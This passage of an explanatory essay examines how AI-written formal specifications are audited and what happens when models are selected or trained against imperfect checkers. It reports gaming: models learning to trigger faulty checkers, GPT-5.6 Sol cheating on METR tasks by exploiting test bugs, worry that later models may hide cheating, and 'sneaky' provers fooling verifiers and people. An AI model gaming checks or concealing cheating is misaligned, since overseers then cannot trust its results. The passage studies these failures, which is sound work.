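Every system produced translations that compiled but failed this test. The gap between the share that compiled and the share that passed ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The largest gap was for an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and try its code in Lean. Of its 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%). Three human reviewers, who did not know the judges' grades, then read the 67 that compiled but failed. The majority found 54 of them unfaithful, so at least a quarter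 of the agent's compiling translations were wrong.

Letting a model see Lean's error messages helped, but the number of statements the judges accepted rose much less than the number that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76.

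The judges' acceptances were fairly reliable. In a random sample of translations by Aristotle, the system that proved the weak version of Erdős's problem, the judges accepted 46, and most human reviewers agreed with them on 44 of those. An expert who read 70 accepted translations by the GPT-5.2 agent considered 67 faithful. In both samples about one accepted statement in 23 was wrong, an error rate low enough for a first filter but too high for the last step of an audit.

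Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. Pairs of them agreed on only 76% to 91% of the Aristotle sample. Two newer models later found errors in two statements that most reviewers had approved, and Lean confirmed both errors. One statement lacked the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

The judges' rejections became much less informative when the translator improved. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. That review is open to doubt because Opus was judging some of its own work and the review procedure had missed about one in six errors on earlier cases. But GPT-5.2 was certainly inconsistent in some cases, because it gave different verdicts on the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean could prove equivalent.

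This would happen even if the judge stayed equally good. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones:

| Unfaithful statements in 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 |

In the second row, only 8% of the alarms are real. The judge misses few errors, but a person who investigates its alarms will spend most of the time on correct statements and may start to dismiss them.

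Eigner and colleagues' framework has much less evidence behind it. They ran its mathematical tools on two claims, the one about n³ − n and the ambiguous maximum of 0.37. They did not run the later audit, which includes changing one condition at a time. The same AI system wrote the code for every tool and all the back-translations, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. They acknowledge this risk and recommend repeating a sample with another model or a person. Nobody has yet measured how many errors the full procedure finds or how much work it saves.

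### Experts, stronger models and delayed outcomes

All these methods need someone to apply them and interpret the result. The main candidates differ in what they can notice and what they cost:

| Auditor | What it detects best | Cost | Delay | Exposure to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A specification that is correct in itself but wrong for the purpose | High, as few people know both the subject and the formal language | Hours for a short statement, possibly years for a long argument | Moderate, since a familiar name or a confident explanation can mislead |
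| Stronger model | Missing conditions and changed numbers across thousands of specifications | Low | Minutes | High if it reads the first system's explanation, and it may share that system's misreadings |
| Delayed outcome | Errors with later consequences, including kinds nobody thought to look for | Whatever the error costs the people it affects | Unknown | Low, though people can explain a bad outcome away |

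In *Formalization of QFT?*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit makes a criticism that probably only an expert could make. It concerns a Lean proof that a simple quantum field satisfies a standard set of axioms. Woit questions the proof's definition of a quantum field theory because it doesn't apply to the fields that matter in fundamental physics. He doesn't doubt the proof itself, which mathematicians have long understood. Comparing the code with the source would not have revealed the problem, since the code follows the source's definition.

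No group of experts could examine every specification that AI agents write in a week, but a model can read them all. Eigner and colleagues propose showing the model only the claim and the specification to limit its exposure to persuasion. People are open to persuasion too. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who heard only one model's case were wrong 22% of the time.

Outcomes can expose an error that every reader missed. If a customer complains about a lost payment and the company didn't count that customer, something is wrong, however convincing the query looked. The complaint doesn't show whether the error is in the query or the table, and it comes only after somebody has lost money. A mathematical statement may have no practical consequences for years. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports researchers' estimates that checking OpenAI's October manuscripts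 could also take years.

A sensible arrangement is to have models screen every specification, have experts review those that other work depends on or that the models disagree about, and use outcomes to measure how often the models and experts were both wrong. Outcomes come too late to protect the first person who relies on a claim.

### Why an expert should read the specification

The case for using experts this way is strongest when the answer is long and the question is short. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture contained hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees for a leading journal spent years on it and could not certify all of it. The conjecture is only that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills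 about 74%. An expert can give a formal version of that statement full attention.

Miranda argues for this division of labour partly because models write faster than people can read, so readers skim and trust what they read. A bare specification also leaves less room for persuasion, since it contains no argument for its own correctness. Miranda admits that shallow reading remains a danger, because the reader still has to understand both the question and its formal version.

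The advantage disappears when the specification depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as with the finite simple groups. It also shrinks when the expert knows the subject but not the specification language. A mathematician who doesn't know about Lean's default inverse could easily approve the faulty statement about matrices. For the count of customers, the right reader may be a manager who knows what the company means by "customer", with someone else to explain the query.

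Sometimes an answer is easier to check than its specification. For example, 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n, because n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, one of which is divisible by 3 and at least one of which is even. A mathematician can confirm this in seconds, without any formal statement.

### Whether the regress returns

If a person has to approve the specification, one could ask who checks that person. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants*, a blog post presented as the summary of a conversation with an AI model, raises this objection to Lean. Every formal proof depends on a human judgement that the formal statement captures the intended claim, and according to the post no machine can verify that judgement. The post concludes that formal verification of mathematics is "pseudoscientific snake oil".

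The objection is correct that human judgement is still needed, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Referees of an ordinary proof must decide whether the theorem states what its author means and also check the argument. With a formal proof, they no longer have to check the argument. Contrary to the post, a wrong formal statement can also sometimes be detected from inside the system. Lean can verify that {0} refutes the statement about matrices, and it can often prove that two versions of a statement are equivalent.

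The post's better argument is that a mathematician who signs a proof and a referee who approves it can be held responsible for it, while a program can't. But a named person can also take responsibility for a specification. That may work better than signing off on a long proof, because the person can read the whole specification.

Checking whether a specification says what was intended therefore brings back the regress of auditors, but in a more manageable form, because successive auditors can all read the same short text and can often turn a disagreement into a precise question, such as what the inverse of 0 is. Nobody certifies the last reader, so confidence in the specification has to come from many people having looked for faults and found none. That is realistic for the Riemann Hypothesis, but much less so for a query that one employee reads once.

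### Shared definitions and mass formalisation

Specifications are rarely independent, because they share definitions. Suppose a library defines "matrix group" too narrowly, as a group of matrices with rational entries. Any theorem that holds for all matrix groups can still be proved, and the kernel will accept the proof. But the theorem now covers less than its name suggests, and so does any later result that builds on it.

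Small error rates add up. If a theorem depends on 50 definitions and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 61%.

These risks matter more now that people plan to formalise mathematics very quickly. *The Infinity Project*, from the US policy institute IFP, describes a $112.5 million grant contest meant to cover all of mathematics within five years. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents have already turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work centred on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told him that the definitions must not "fight with each other". Avoiding such conflicts is necessary, but a definition can be too narrow without conflicting with anything.

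In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warned against this haste in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. All seven are experienced formalisers who use AI and would like nearly all of mathematics to be formalised. But they consider a poor formalisation of existing results worse than none, because it could waste money, discourage good research and make a later attempt harder. They point out that many of the written results in OpenAI's release differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

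They also describe how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. The other team tried to clean up the generated code, decided this wasn't worth the effort, and wrote its own version with AI assistance. They argue that code nobody uses has little value once a theorem is no longer in doubt.

People also find errors in a definition by using it, since applying it to a familiar example or deriving a known result from it tests it. Mathlib's definitions earned their reputation through this kind of testing. If agents produce a library faster than people can use it, people will not do most of this testing. Other agents could do some of it, but if they share the first agents' misreading, they may build a large and consistent theory of the wrong object.

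One response is to gather AI formalisation into a single open library that people direct and AI systems write. Reservoir describes Tau Ceti, the library behind the formal classification of finite simple groups, as an attempt to do this. In a shared library, an expert can check a definition once for everyone, but an unnoticed error also reaches everyone. Correcting a definition after ten thousand theorems depend on it could mean reproving many of them, so the best time for an expert to read it is before the agents start building on it.

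## What happens when systems are selected or trained against the check

A loose test or a wrong definition does little harm if an AI system rarely produces wrong answers that pass because of it. But developers often run a system many times and keep whatever passes the check, or train it to produce more of what passes. Both practices favour wrong answers that pass the check as well as correct ones. A check that works well on ordinary output can therefore be much less reliable on the output that reaches the reader.

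### How many accepted answers are correct

Let c be the share of a system's answers that are correct, and f the share of its wrong answers that the checker accepts. Assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. Out of all the answers, a share c is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − c)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

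Suppose f is 2%, and the system gives 100,000 answers to an easier problem and 100,000 to a harder one:

| | Easier problem (c = 20%) | Harder problem (c = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 20,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1,600 | 1,998 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 93% | 5% |

On the harder problem, the checker accepts about 20 wrong answers for every correct one, even though its error rate is the same as on the easier problem. Someone who had tried it only on the easier problem could reasonably conclude that its verdicts are reliable.

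An auditor can find a warning sign of this in a log of all the attempts, but not in the one answer that passed. The checker accepts 21.6% of the answers to the easier problem but only 2.1% of the answers to the harder one, hardly more than the 2% it would accept if every answer were wrong.

If f, the rate at which the check accepts wrong answers, is exactly 0, every accepted answer is correct, even if the system is rarely right. Proof assistants are therefore well suited to long searches, provided that the kernel has no exploitable bug and the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended claim.

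### Trying again until something passes

Further attempts don't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct if the attempts are independent and f stays the same. On each attempt, the system has probability c of producing a correct answer and probability (1 − c)f of producing a wrong answer that passes. Otherwise it tries again with the same probabilities. The first answer to pass is therefore as likely to be correct as any other accepted answer.

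Making more attempts raises the chance that one passes. On the harder problem, a single attempt passes about 2% of the time, so the reader usually gets no answer. Within 100 attempts, at least one passes about 88% of the time, and the reader gets a wrong answer about 84% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early statement of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and measured it on short programming tasks. They let various models try each task many times, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and used a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. The limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to newer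 models too.

The results were worse than the simple formula suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of answers correct, and the other 42% as hard, with 13% correct. They set f at 25%. For 100 tasks, these values give:

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct |
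|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42% |
| 4 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 38% |

Most easy tasks pass at once, so later attempts are nearly all on hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, and if it does ten times as much harm, it is best not to start. In the experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. Wrong answers rose much more gradually for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

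### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula holds for any kind of checking error if f is the same on every attempt. The pattern of the errors determines what an auditor can do about them.

Running the check twice, like adding a second checker or a second specification, helps only if the errors are independent. If wrong answers pass because of chance timing, a second run raises the share of correct answers on the harder problem from 5% to 71%. If the checker makes the same mistake every time it checks a particular answer, the auditor needs a different check.

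False acceptances can also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a company has many tasks as hard as the harder problem, and the tests accept anything on 2% of them and only correct answers on the rest. After one attempt at each task, still only 5% of the accepted answers are correct. But if the system keeps trying until every task passes, about 98% will be correct, because wrong answers can pass on only 2% of the tasks. This takes about a thousand attempts per task. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the false acceptances, so real benchmarks probably lie between this case and a uniform f.

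The most harmful pattern in the checker's errors is one the system can learn. The system's wrong answers then increasingly become the kind the checker accepts, and f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rises. If c, the share of all answers that are correct, is 20%, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 93% when f is 2% to 33% when f is 50%. When f reaches 100%, that share is 20%, the same as with no check.

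### Training with random errors

Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to train models on mathematics and programming. The model gives several answers to each problem, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes an answer more likely if its verdict is better than the group's average and less likely if it is worse. If the checker accepts every answer or rejects every answer, the model learns nothing from that problem, because no verdict differs from the average.

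Random errors in the checker weaken this contrast but don't reverse it. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, selection or training over thousands of problems still favors correct answers.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, inverting every verdict for a randomly chosen share of the groups. They then scored the model with correct verdicts on 90 other problems. With no inversions, it scored 0.890 out of 1 late in training, compared with a best score of 0.487 before training. With 20% of groups inverted, the score was within one percentage point of 0.890, and with 30% it was two points lower. These figures are approximate, since the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

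The errors were new each time the model was given a problem, so there was no consistent weakness it could learn to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model that judged whether the code would pass, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a larger judge, the peak was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. They ran each judge only once, so the exact gap is uncertain.

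If developers know the error rates, they can correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each verdict v, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, with (v − f) / (1 − f − r), where f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and r is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With f at 10% and r at 20%, an acceptance counts as about 1.29 and a rejection as about −0.14. A correct answer then earns an average of 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14), and a wrong answer earns an average of 0. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, training with this correction came close to training with accurate verdicts.

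Another experiment used errors that depended partly on how the model wrote its answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without a correction, a small model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. With the correction, accuracy rose to 31.2%, so the correction helped even though its assumptions no longer held.

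### Training with errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific faults in an otherwise perfect checker. Their two models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that the models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker.

| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
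|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy at moderate error rates |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning at first, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Improvement, then a standstill below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer with a keyword that goes with sound working | Improvement, then a standstill |
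| Accepts any answer with a keyword that goes with a bad habit | Collapse to almost zero |

When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of the 500 training steps. Nearly all the answers in a group then got the same verdict, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because the models learned a whole way of answering along with each one. With one keyword, a model opened its answer differently but still did the sum, while with the other it made up a result instead of doing the sum.

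The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted only half the original range of near misses, those on one side of the correct answer. Its initial error rate was lower, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed their guesses toward that side. An auditor who compared error rates before training would have preferred this checker, even though it led to worse results.

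Using the perfect checker on one step in ten prevented most of the standstills, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever triggered the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct working.

These are small models doing sums with artificial faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found the same pattern in more realistic settings. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. Other false acceptances do less damage. In one study the review cites, loose programming tests raised the training score by 8.4 points, while true accuracy rose by only 0.2. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

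A higher score after training doesn't show that the checker was any good. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the problems.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

These problems also affect measurements of leading models. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

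| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same runs. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But the 11.3-hour estimate could also be too high, because it includes any cheating that METR missed. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

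METR had to look at how the model reached its results to decide which ones to count, so the audit didn't end with the tests' verdicts. Its post doesn't establish why the model cheats so much. Training on imperfect tests is a plausible cause, but METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less cheating, since that model might have learned to hide it. Training a model against a cheating detector raises the same problem as training it against a test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

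### What systems leave out

The systems discussed so far had to answer a given question. An AI system that writes a report also chooses which claims to make, and rewarding it for checkable claims could influence that choice.

Suppose a developer trains the system that investigated the lost payments by giving it one point for each claim that a checker accepts and taking one away for every other claim. The theorem, the test result, the quotation and the count earn four points. A sentence about what caused the fault has no accepted check, so adding it reduces the score to three even if it is true. Training would therefore favour a report that omits the cause, even though the company wanted to know it. Without the penalty, the pressure would be weaker, but a system with limited space would still score higher by filling it with quotations that are easy to check.

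This is a conjecture about reports, but experiments support parts of it. Models do change the form of their answers to suit a checker. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese. Models can also replace a general claim with narrow ones. In a test described by Gupta and Joshi, models had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels came out right. Models trained with such checks often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter check, which a list of labels could not pass, almost eliminated this in training.

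None of these experiments shows a system leaving the most important step out of an ordinary report because nobody could check that step. Leaving out a claim also isn't always bad. If the system is usually wrong about causes, the company may be better off without its guess, as long as the report says the cause is unknown.

A developer could reduce the risk by setting the questions beforehand, as an auditor sets a specification. The company would ask what caused the fault, and a report without an answer would fail, but "not established" would be acceptable. A program can confirm that the report has an entry under that question. Someone still has to judge whether the entry answers it, and whether the system enters "not established" too readily.

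### What rewarding checkable output gains

Rewarding answers that pass a check also makes models much better at the task, as it did for Plesner and colleagues' model even with the larger of the two imperfect judges. A rise in c, the share of answers that are correct, can offset a rise in f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts. If training raises c from 20% to 90%, f can rise from 2% to 72% before the share of accepted answers that are correct falls back to its original 93%. Problems that remain very hard have no such margin. If c stays at 0.1%, doubling f to 4% cuts that share from about 5% to about 2%.

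Training can also make answers easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained three kinds of model in turn. Small verifiers learned to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifiers accepted, and "sneaky" provers learned to write wrong solutions that fooled them. During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful provers' solutions, even though only small models had served as checkers in training.

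The same people got worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions. Learning to satisfy a checker can therefore make wrong answers more convincing to people, as well as making correct ones clearer. The benefit depends on rewarding provers for being correct as well as accepted, which Kirchner and colleagues could do because they knew the right answers.

Researchers have since tried to get the benefits when the right answers are unknown or the checker is weak. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer to a problem served as the reference answer only if Lean could check a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. After researchers strengthened the graders for a set of AI agents, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

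In another study, researchers searched for inputs that fooled a language-model judge and retrained the judge to reject them. Retraining prevented all eight training collapses that false acceptances had caused with the original judge. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A model that trained for longer might have found them too.
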